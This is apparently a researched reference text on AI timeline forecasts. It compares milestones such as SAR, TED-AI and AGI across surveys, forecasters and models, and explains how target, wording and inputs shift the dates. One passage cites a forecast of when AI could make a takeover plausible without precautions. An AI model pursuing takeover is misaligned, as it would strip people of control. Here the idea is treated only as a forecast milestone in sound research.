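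In November the team changed its headline milestone to SAR. Lifland and colleagues now all think SAR will more likely than not arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier mainly because of METR's new estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

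Several rough calculations support the new date. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives SAR in July or September 2027, and extending the uplift that employees report gives mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date, February 2027. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, its August version had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one METR's estimate implies, so the team kept only the simulations that matched that acceleration and took their median.

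Keeping only the simulations that match METR's number works if the model is sound and its settings were just too cautious. If the model describes AI research wrongly, the remaining simulations, which have the most extreme settings, may have matched it for the wrong reasons. The team looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion, so the February date deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

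The headline milestone was SC in April 2025, AC in December 2025 and SAR in November 2026. The year 2027 was among the most likely for SC, included Kokotajlo's August median for AC, and is now the likely year for SAR. Kokotajlo had brought SAR forward by more than a year in three months, but someone who followed only the year would think that the forecast had hardly changed.

The November dates, like the August ones, depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, yet Lifland and colleagues call for the whole industry to pause. If companies paused and SAR did not arrive in 2027, that would not show that the forecast was wrong.

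Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the evidence but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if AI were still well short of it at the end of 2028. Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" for both SAR and TED-AI, and Tadepalli uses it for TED-AI. In the AI Futures Model, ASI is a milestone beyond SAR and TED-AI, so a prediction of "superintelligence in 2027" can refer to any of the three.

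Tadepalli accepts that faster progress at Anthropic is evidence for automated AI research, but does not accept that TED-AI will soon follow. An AI that excels at AI research may still need data from law, medicine or management to match the experts in those fields, and collecting that data could take a long time however fast AI research goes. METR's estimate covers only the pace of AI development, so someone who expects this delay need not move their date for TED-AI as far as their date for SAR.

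## Surveys and forecasters: how dates change when the same people are asked about different targets

Two models with different targets usually have different authors, so a gap between their dates may come from the people rather than the targets. Surveys can separate these causes by asking the same people about several targets or by assigning questions at random. Either way, the people behind each date are alike, so any gap comes from the content or framing of the questions.

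### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Some participants estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others estimated when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, which it calls "full automation of labor". Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

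| | Every task (1,714 answers) | Every occupation (774 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

Respondents' date for occupations is 69 years later than their date for tasks, but by the definitions it should be about the same or earlier. People do an occupation by doing tasks, so machines that do every task better than humans should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know what causes it.

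Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people asked about occupations were more sceptical by chance, especially as the gap appeared in all three surveys. But the two sets of questions differed in more than the target. Before giving a date for all occupations, participants estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for a job they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all of them. Participants asked about tasks were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, while those asked about occupations were not. Participants may also think that a job is more than the tasks in it, which would be a real difference between the targets. The survey can't separate these explanations because the differences always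 occurred together. Asking about tasks after the same list of jobs would help to separate them.

The method of averaging probably widens the gap. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. That year depends heavily on the people who expect the event to be centuries away. If 40% of participants gave it almost no chance this century, the others' average probability would have to reach 83% for the overall average to reach 50% this century. Such a group has much less influence on the year in which the average reaches 10%, and the 10% dates for the two questions are only ten years apart.

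The form of the question changed the dates even when the target and its definition stayed the same. Half the participants gave probabilities for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the years in which they expected the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the people given set years reached 50% after 34 years, and the people given set probabilities reached it after 17. This difference can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the published dates combine both forms.

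Grace and colleagues also tried a third approach, asking researchers what share of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for every task and far from the 93 years forecast for every occupation.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the survey's median date for AGI as 2047 or 2116, "depending on the definition". The definitions are too similar to explain a 69-year gap. Although the survey is good evidence that wording can change a date by decades, it gives little reason to think that AI researchers believe the two events are decades apart.

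### Surveys since 2023

A newer round of the survey would show whether the gap persists. Replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. By January 2026, AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, had added an explanation of its methods to its blog but no new results.

Epoch AI analysed a 2025 survey by the website AI Digest that used the same definition of HLMI. Half of its 421 participants expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date of 2047. Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior and as expecting advanced AI unusually early. Because the target was the same, the difference must come from who was asked, when they were asked or how their answers were combined.

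A survey from spring 2026 is more useful for comparing targets, because one panel dated two of them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a year or so ahead. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

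| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, for no more than five times the cost. A footnote to the same post describes the target as beating top human performance, which is harder. The 20-year gap between the two dates is much easier to interpret than the 69-year gap in the researchers' survey, because the same experts gave both dates and doing a day's programming is obviously a smaller achievement than outperforming most lawyers, accountants and managers.

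The AGI date of 2050 assumes that the panel agrees by 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement this century and, if it came this century, a 50% chance of it coming by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is about 2057.

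Both dates are later than the AI researchers' 2047 for HLMI, although HLMI is the harder target because it includes physical work, covers every task instead of 90% of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel's dates may be later partly because it was asked when most of its members would agree, and agreement can lag behind the event. Still, ranking the targets' difficulty by their dates in the two surveys would give the wrong order.

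The software date, the nearer of the two, looked too late before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% success took a human about an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR reported just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, close to the 3.4 hours the median expert expected by the end of the year. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than six months. An expert who moved only the software date earlier would widen the gap between it and the AGI date, while one who took the result as evidence of faster progress in general would move both dates earlier.

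### Forecasters' inputs and their own answers

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks worked in teams on long-range questions. Some questions were close to inputs in Cotra's biological anchors model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, including how much developers would spend on the largest AI experiment and how quickly algorithms would improve. The institute put the forecasters' answers into both models, keeping each model's own compute requirement, and compared the results with what the same group said when asked directly about transformative AI (TAI).

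Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 with the superforecasters' inputs, compared with Cotra's own overall median of 2050 in 2020. Spending is the largest cause of the difference. The superforecasters' answers imply that spending on the largest training run doubles every 8.4 years, whereas Cotra had it doubling about every two and a half. In ten years, spending grows 16-fold at her rate and 2.3-fold at theirs. Compared with Cotra, they also expected the price of compute to fall more slowly, but algorithms to improve faster.

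The Direct Approach gives earlier dates with the same people's views. Hadshar reports medians of 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2036 with Epoch AI's. With the superforecasters' views on spending and algorithms, the other model gives 2090. The 25-year difference comes mainly from the two models' different estimates of how much compute TAI needs.

Both dates are probably too late, because some of the inputs were already wrong. The superforecasters expected the most expensive experiment by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-4 had cost about $50 million by August 2022, before the tournament ended. The tournament's questions also didn't exactly match the models' inputs. For example, the tournament asked for the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

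A survey after the tournament asked for direct forecasts. It defined TAI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous high by more than 15%. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would. These are the probabilities for 2070:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| TAI, from the Direct Approach with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
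| TAI, from biological anchors with their inputs | about 35% | – |
| AGI, asked directly | 13% | 25% |
| TAI, asked directly | 3.75% | 16% |

The gap between 35% and 3.75% is partly due to the forecasts' different targets. Cotra's model estimates when training TAI becomes affordable, while the survey's definition of TAI requires growth that is visible in economic statistics. The difference in growth thresholds can't explain the gap, because the survey's 15% is easier to reach than the roughly 32% implied by Cotra's definition.

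Comparing the forecasts for AGI and TAI gives a rough idea of how much the growth condition matters. Superforecasters gave AGI 3.5 times the probability they gave TAI, and experts gave it 1.6 times. Many superforecasters apparently think AI could replace human labour without producing 15% growth in any year before 2070. The models' probabilities are 2.6 to 4 times higher still than the forecasters' probabilities for AGI. That gap reflects both the delay between affordable training and a cheap working product and the forecasters' disbelief in the models. Hadshar thinks it very likely that the forecasters would reject the Direct Approach's assumptions, and their comments during the tournament suggest they would reject Cotra's too. Nobody asked them how likely AGI would be if the compute were already affordable, which would have separated their doubts about compute from their other doubts.

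Their answers also contradict one another. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of 15% growth in some year by 2070, but only 3% by 2100. The experts' medians were 16% and 10%. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070. If everyone in a group had followed that rule, the group's medians would have followed it too, so some individuals must have given inconsistent answers. This may be because one question used the term "transformative AI" and the other only described the growth.

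*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the survey with two more targets from the tournament. The first was the date when a publicly known AI system would first pass four tests, for which the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions from many fields of expertise, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The second target was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and about 75% by 2100.

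It makes sense for AI that passes four tests to come well before AI that can replace all human labour. The Bostrom forecast is harder to reconcile with the survey. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but those in the survey gave AGI itself only a 13% chance by 2070. Bostrom's standard for AGI might be lower than the survey's. The tournament also rewarded accuracy and had forecasters discuss their answers in teams, whereas the survey did neither. About 30 superforecasters answered the tournament questions, compared with 78 in the survey, but counting only people who took part in both hardly changes the tournament medians.

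The XPT therefore supports the view that AI will first pass a set of tests, then be able to replace human labour, and then produce explosive growth. Its estimates of the years between these steps are much less reliable, because the same people gave inconsistent probabilities for a single event.

### One forecaster, several milestones

A forecaster who works on AI full time should be more consistent than a survey participant who spends a few minutes on each question. AI Futures Project reports that in April 2025, Lifland's median for the Superhuman Coder (SC), an AI that takes over coding, was 2030. He added one year to get 2031 for AGI, by which he meant Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches top experts at nearly everything. In the researchers' survey, by contrast, rewording nearly the same target changed the date by 69 years.

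Kokotajlo's gap was similar, with medians at the end of December 2025 of 2030 for the Automated Coder (AC) and 2031 for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). He got both by adding a year to the AI Futures Model's results with his settings, so the gap between them came from the model. Whole-year medians give only a rough gap, though, since 2030 and 2031 could be one month apart or almost two years. The team's later updates list the same AC forecast as late 2029, and in January 2026 he gave December 2030 for TED-AI, which is supposed to be harder than SAR.

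By then, Lifland's gap had grown to around two and a half years, with medians of 2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI. It grew partly because it now started from AC, which is easier to reach than SC. The model's own dates were about three years further apart than his. Lifland moved its AC date about a year and a half later, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, and moved its TED-AI date about a year and a half earlier. He thinks the model makes progress after AC too slow because it leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and the automation of the wider economy.

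He also estimated how long the whole takeoff from AC to superintelligence (ASI) would take. With his settings, the model gave a 26% chance that it would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. His own estimates were 30% and 60%, which put his median between one and three years but left a 40% chance of a longer takeoff. Given those beliefs, superintelligence could come a few months after automated coding or more than a decade after it.

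Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, chose a different early milestone, the point at which AI helps an AI company's researchers as much as if they all worked ten times as fast. In January 2025 Greenblatt gave this a 25% chance by January 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, and later moved the dates to October 2027 and January 2031. Greenblatt's median forecast was that AI able to automate virtually all remote work would follow one and a half years after this milestone, and that AI capable enough to make an immediate takeover very plausible without precautions would follow two years after it.

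Cotra replied that her timelines were now roughly similar, perhaps a year later for the 25% date and one or two years later for the 50% date. That puts her median for the tenfold speed-up at 2031 or 2032. A commenter compared this with her 2020 model, in which the chance of TAI by those years was about 10%, and concluded that her probability had risen about fivefold.

The comparison mixes two targets, and correcting for this could make the rise larger or smaller. The 2020 figure is the chance that developers could afford the training run. Cotra's chance of TAI existing by 2031 was probably lower, which would make the rise more than fivefold. But the newer figure is for a tenfold speed-up of AI research, a much weaker milestone than TAI, even after she lowered the bar for TAI in 2022. Her new chance of TAI by 2031 must therefore be below 50%, which would make the rise smaller. Her reply gives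 no date for TAI, so we can't tell which correction is larger.

Greenblatt's more recent forecasts put long but easily checked programming tasks well ahead of full automation of AI research. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks, provided the results were easy and cheap to check. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, two years later, at just under 30%, almost double his earlier estimate of 15%.

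### Why medians do not add

In the discussion of Cotra's reply, one commenter put TAI about two years after the tenfold speed-up but gave a median of less than two years for the wait between them. Both can be true because a forecaster's median date for a later milestone need not equal the median date for the earlier one plus the median wait.

Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely. X might be the automation of coding and Y superintelligence.

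| | X arrives | Years from X to Y | Y arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2027 | 10 | 2037 |
| Second future | 2030 | 1 | 2031 |
| Third future | 2045 | 1 | 2046 |
| Median | 2030 | 1 | 2037 |
| Average | 2034 | 4 | 2038 |

The median date for X is 2030 and the median gap between X and Y is one year, but the median date for Y is 2037, not 2031. In the future where X arrives earliest, Y takes much longer to follow, so that future gives the earliest date for X but the middle date for Y. The average date for X and the average gap do add up to the average date for Y (2034 + 4 = 2038), but forecasters seldom publish averages, because a small chance of a very late date shifts an average a lot.

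Medians would add if the futures were in the same order by date as by length of wait. If the ten-year wait came in the third future instead, Y would arrive in 2028, 2031 or 2055, and its median would be 2031. The AI Futures Model is closer to this case, since its simulations with early dates also tend to have fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo isn't sure that is right. He partly suspects that if automated coding comes late, companies will by then have so much compute that takeoff will be extremely fast. Late dates for AC would then come with short gaps, as in the table, and adding the medians could give the wrong date for superintelligence even if both medians were accurate.

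A small chance of a very long gap between X and Y can make the median date for Y later without changing the median gap, even when the gap is unrelated to the date of X. Lifland gives a 40% chance of a takeoff longer than three years, which could have this effect. His date of 2032 for AC and his median gap of one to three years therefore don't imply a median for ASI between 2033 and 2035.

For the same reason, subtracting one median date from another doesn't reliably give the median wait between them. In Davidson's simulations, the median dates for automating 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks were five years apart, but the median takeoff, the time from the first milestone to the second, was 2.9 years. A reader who wants to know how long someone expects that wait to be needs the person's forecast of the wait, or at least their probabilities of reaching each milestone by the same years.

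### A most likely year compared with a median

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project replied with a correction that also named *The Independent*, *The Washington Post*, the *Daily Mirror* and the business magazine *Inc.*

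Most of these reports started from 2027, the year the AI 2027 team had thought most likely. They took the new date from the AI Futures Model's output with every input at its median or, in one case, from the medians Kokotajlo had posted on social media. The most likely year in a forecast often comes years before the median, so part of the apparent delay would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind. Four of the reports also attributed the model website's default date to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's settings. Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo.

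Comparing each forecaster's old median with his new one gives a smaller change. Counting from the middle of the original year, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's new median gives a delay of seven or eight years, at least twice the change in either forecaster's own median.

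The team accepted some of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. The scenario itself had also left room for confusion. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the team had tried to write what it thought most likely on the main points, but for timelines one could debate "whether that means the median or the mode or whatever".

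The correction included a graph of both men's medians for AGI since 2018, but Kokotajlo's figures on it are for different targets. His early figures are for machines reaching parity with humans and for HLMI. The figure for November 2020 is for the "point of no return", after which people could no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI. Later ones are for the automation of 99% of remote jobs and for the start of an intelligence explosion. On the graph, his median falls from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. He may have changed his mind a great deal that year, but the first date is for HLMI and the second is for the point of no return, which could come years before any AI meets the definition of HLMI.

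## Forecasts of the same target: how much disagreement remains

The surveys asked the same people about different targets. This section instead compares forecasts of the same target that differ in forecaster, model or data. In 2023, three specialists gave dates for one target that spanned 36 years, which suggests that different targets don't cause most of the disagreement over dates.

### Three dates for the automation of remote jobs

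In Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written discussion from November 2023, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away (roughly 2027), Cotra's was 13 (roughly 2037) and Erdil's was 40 (roughly the mid-2060s).

Cotra and Erdil differed mainly in how far they trusted compute-based models. Erdil said that if he accepted Davidson's model, he would more or less agree with Cotra's date. But he saw only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think the model had captured most of what mattered. If it had missed something important, he knew of no other clear route to such AI and expected a much longer wait. He gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

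A doubt of that size can move a median by decades. Suppose Erdil thought AI had an 80% chance of replacing remote workers within 40 years if the model was right, and a 20% chance if it was wrong. If he thought the two cases equally likely, his overall chance would be 50%, so his median would be 40 years away even though he agrees with Cotra about the model's result.

Cotra replied that "more compute will help" is a very broad idea, and that the people who used it had come closest to predicting when AI would get interesting. She thought Moravec's old forecast looked very good. Erdil was less impressed because, as he understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If it happened in 2037, the wait would have been 49 years instead of 22. Erdil also distrusted his own judgement. He had once accepted Cotra's evolution anchor as a solid upper bound,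 and only later noticed that it ignored a selection effect, because intelligent beings only find themselves where evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was. The correction turned out not to matter.

Erdil's main technical doubt was about transfer, the ability to use what one has learned in a very different setting. Human brains, for example, evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies. He expected the AI systems of the early 2030s to be very good at some things and strangely bad at others, which would make them valuable but unable to replace people throughout the economy. He would have changed his mind substantially if an AI trained on other kinds of video games had become decent at a first-person shooter after an hour's play. Cotra didn't expect much better transfer soon either, but she thought developers could manage without it by training AI directly on AI research.

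Similarly, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same scores next year and still give dates decades apart.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both accepted the compute-based approach, but Kokotajlo's estimate of the compute required was a few orders of magnitude lower. He thought developers could train an AI mostly on short tasks and add relatively few long ones. His example combined 100 trillion predictions of the next moment with 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If each prediction takes one second, each part totals 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, so adding the long tasks only doubles the compute. Training on 100 trillion of the long tasks would take a million times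 as much compute as training on the short ones.

By 2023 Cotra largely agreed with him about this. She still expected more difficulty than he did because language models learned new things much less efficiently than people and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. Useful products had also taken longer than she expected, with those of 2023 about as good as she had imagined for 2021. Kokotajlo accepted the point about products but thought an AI company could use its own systems for research long before they were ready for the public.

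They also allowed for delays differently. Kokotajlo could easily imagine the target being reached in 2025, so he doubled the remaining time and got 2027. He didn't think forecasts based on trends should be adjusted this way, since people don't halve the slope of Moore's law to account for late projects. Cotra thought Kokotajlo's timetable left too little room for things going wrong, and Erdil had the same criticism of Cotra's timetable.

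Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed less than the nine years between their medians suggest. In 2023 companies could still scale up quickly by spending more on chips that were already available, but after three or four years they would need new chip factories and data centres. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace remote workers before then, and Kokotajlo gave about 50%. Cotra expected progress to slow once companies had to build these facilities, so her probability took much longer to reach 50%. She said the difference between 25% and 50% is about one bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about.

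The three had the same target but weren't forecasting under quite the same conditions. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would delay AI by no more than a year. Cotra included regulation and caution among many possible causes of delay, and Erdil treated them as examples of factors he might be missing. These differences probably explain little of the 36-year gap, because Erdil's doubts were mostly about whether the approach would work.

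The participants disagreed about the target again near the end of the discussion. Kokotajlo described a scenario that ended with superintelligence in late 2026, and each participant estimated how likely AGI by 2027 would be if the events in the scenario came true one after another.

| Latest event in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| AI agents become popular assistants | 65% | 37% | 12% |
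| AI reportedly doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does basically all the research at an AI company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised Cotra. Erdil had taken the last event to mean that AI could run the whole company, which he would already have called AGI. He said that if AI could do only the research, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all. On the research-only reading, he and Kokotajlo would have been about 65 percentage points apart. The table doesn't show this gap because the two had different events in mind.

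By early 2025 Erdil had shortened his median forecast from 40 years away to 30. AI had progressed faster than he expected in some respects, and the growth in AI companies' revenue particularly impressed him. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027, so their forecasts remained almost three decades apart.

### The Superhuman Coder with different inputs

The three people in that discussion each made their own forecast, so readers have to infer from their arguments where they diverged. In 2025, professional forecasters at FutureSearch used the same model as Lifland and Jurkovic to forecast when the Superhuman Coder (SC) would arrive. They entered their own estimates into the method that adds up the time needed for each missing ability. FutureSearch's median was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After allowing for factors outside the model, the medians were 2033, 2030 and 2028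 respectively.

According to FutureSearch's Schwarz, both groups roughly agreed on when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks from which the method starts, but disagreed about what would come next. Schwarz gives one figure for the AI 2027 authors at each step, which is sometimes a little lower than Lifland's own.

| What the AI must also be able to do | AI 2027 authors (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
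|---|---|---|
| Work in very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 4.5 | 18.3 |
| Meet the cost and speed conditions | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 4.3 | 14.7 |

The differences add up to about 39 months. This total doesn't have to equal the gap between the published dates, because medians don't add and the simulation also includes AI's help with research.

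The largest difference, 14 months, is for working without clear feedback. Developers train AI on coding partly by running tests that show whether a program works. Schwarz argues that if a project takes a person six months and has no such test, it is hard to see how researchers could create the training data or check the AI's results in much less time. Lifland and Jurkovic expected longer time horizons to solve more of this problem. Progress on easily checked tasks had also affected real work less than they expected.

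For large codebases, AI 2027 extended a trend in how much code AI could handle. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines of a 500,000-line program was a different kind of work from making small changes, and might require new training methods. It thought the problem most likely to have been overlooked was teamwork among AI agents, which have to decide which approach to try first, divide the work and combine the results.

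Seven of the 39 months come from the cost and speed conditions. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the price of running a given AI to keep falling about fiftyfold a year, and FutureSearch expected closer to tenfold. A target defined by skill alone would remove most of this disagreement, so how much forecasters of the same target disagree depends partly on the target.

The gap between the two groups soon narrowed to two years. In May 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published corrections to the model that moved Lifland's result with this method from 2028 to 2030. FutureSearch's 2032 result came from the uncorrected version, so the two-year gap may understate the disagreement. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that the AI 2027 authors' dates for SC kept moving closer to FutureSearch's during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier dates in the first quarter of 2026.

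Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree with each other, although they built the later AI Futures Model together. In April 2026, after much the same evidence had moved both their dates earlier, their medians for the Automated Coder (AC), a somewhat easier target than SC, were still two years apart. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland thinks the biggest difference, apart from the model's inputs, is intuition. He says that when Kokotajlo considers recent progress in coding agents, AC in 2027 or 2028 feels right to him, but it feels too early to Lifland.

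### One team, one target and a five-year change

The same team's forecast of the same target can also change a lot. With every input set to Lifland's median, the April 2025 model that extended the trend in time horizons gave January 2027 for SC, and the December 2025 model gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the change roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
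|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before SC arrives | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in a company's compute and research staff | 1 year later |
| Limited compute for experiments | 1 year later |

About seven months of the first year came from evidence that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success had grown more slowly than the April model predicted. The new version doesn't account for the strong performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the easier measure of 50% success.

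The two years in the second row are partly due to a mistake in the April model about diminishing returns. If AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software in that model would improve twice as fast forever. In reality, each improvement is harder to find than the last, so a constant amount of extra help has less and less effect.

The April model also overestimated how much early AI systems would speed up research. Suppose an SC would make research nine times as fast. The model was meant to assume that an AI halfway to an SC, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would make research three times as fast, since multiplying by three twice gives nine. The December model assumes a much smaller speedup at the halfway point. About half of this difference came from a programming error and half from the team's choice of a more cautious method.

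The April model treated research staff as the only input to software progress. The December version also includes the compute needed for experiments, so a company can't speed up research indefinitely just by adding AI workers.

If the April model is set so that each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of effective compute as the last, it gives September 2028, and the change is three and a quarter years instead of five. The team uses the five-year figure because, in that comparison, doublings get easier in both versions.

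None of the five-year shift in the forecast is due to a change of target. The team did change its main milestone from SC to AC at the same time, and with Lifland's settings the new model gave a median of late 2030 for AC. Comparing that with the old SC date of 2027 would have shown a shift of less than four years, because AC was the easier target.

Lifland's forecast of 2030 had been less sensitive to these mistakes because he had already allowed for undiscovered errors in the models. The team says correcting the model changed its views more than the new evidence did. A five-year difference between two outside groups' models could likewise come from errors in one of the models, and readers can't find them by comparing definitions.

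### Davidson's model with newer data

The date Davidson's model gives depends heavily on its inputs. With his settings, it originally gave 2040 for AI that could do all cognitive tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that newer data move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and Astral Codex Ten reports that Crox's recalculation gave 2030.

Faster growth in effective compute explains part of the change. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. They expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while the newer estimate is that it triples each year. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold improvement and the second about 59,000-fold.

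Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI (TAI) because researchers couldn't test their improvements directly on an AI that didn't exist yet. Later research found that algorithms improve at very different rates on different tasks. The old image test was easy by then and left little room for improvement, while the most advanced AI systems could still improve a lot.

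Astral Codex Ten attributes the move to 2030 to the new growth rates, but Crox also changed the compute requirement. He estimated that 2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of them. Starting from the effective compute of the 2024 systems, Crox calculated that full automation would need 2×10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

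The faster growth alone moves the date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moves it to 2032. Together they move it to late 2028. Crox's overall figure of around 2030 also allows for slower scenarios, including one in which full automation comes in 2035.

The lower compute requirement is less well supported than the new growth rates, because Crox based it on what AI could do in AI research, while Davidson's target covers all cognitive work. If AI is unusually good at coding, it will be able to do a larger share of the tasks in AI research than in law or management, and the method will underestimate the compute needed for all cognitive work. The new growth rates don't have this problem, and they alone bring the date forward by more than five years.

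### Converting the dates to one target

These comparisons show that forecasts of the same target still disagree widely, but they don't show how much of the spread between the main models comes from their different targets. Estimating that requires dates for the same event. The conversion below, which is this reference's own calculation, turns each date into an estimate of the year when AI can do all cognitive tasks at expert level.

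The date of each forecast also matters, because forecasters tend to move in the same direction as news arrives. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows 15 researchers and forecasting groups using roughly one definition, AI that does most cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The gap between a 2020 forecast and a 2025 forecast therefore reflects five years of news as well as disagreement, so the calculation treats such pairs separately from forecasts made within about a year of each other.

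Each conversion uses a short gap of one year and a long gap of five:

- For SC, one year is what Lifland added in April 2025 to get from SC to AI that matches top experts. The long gap comes from the December 2025 model, which gives December 2031 for SC and mid-2036 for the later milestone, rounded up to five years.
- For affordable TAI, one year is the time needed to train the AI. The long gap adds four years for the tenfold increase in compute that Davidson thought all cognitive tasks would require. Four years is about how long this takes on Cotra's trends once spending has reached its limit.
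- Barnett's 2023 forecast is for AI's effect on the world, which comes after the ability, so the gap is subtracted.
- Davidson's model needs no change. Neither does GATE, which nominally covers all tasks but leaves out the robots needed for physical ones.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests ten years as a simple estimate of how long AI will take to spread through the economy, half as long as personal computers took. The long gap for Barnett's forecast is five years, half that estimate, because world output could jump by 30% before AI was in use everywhere.

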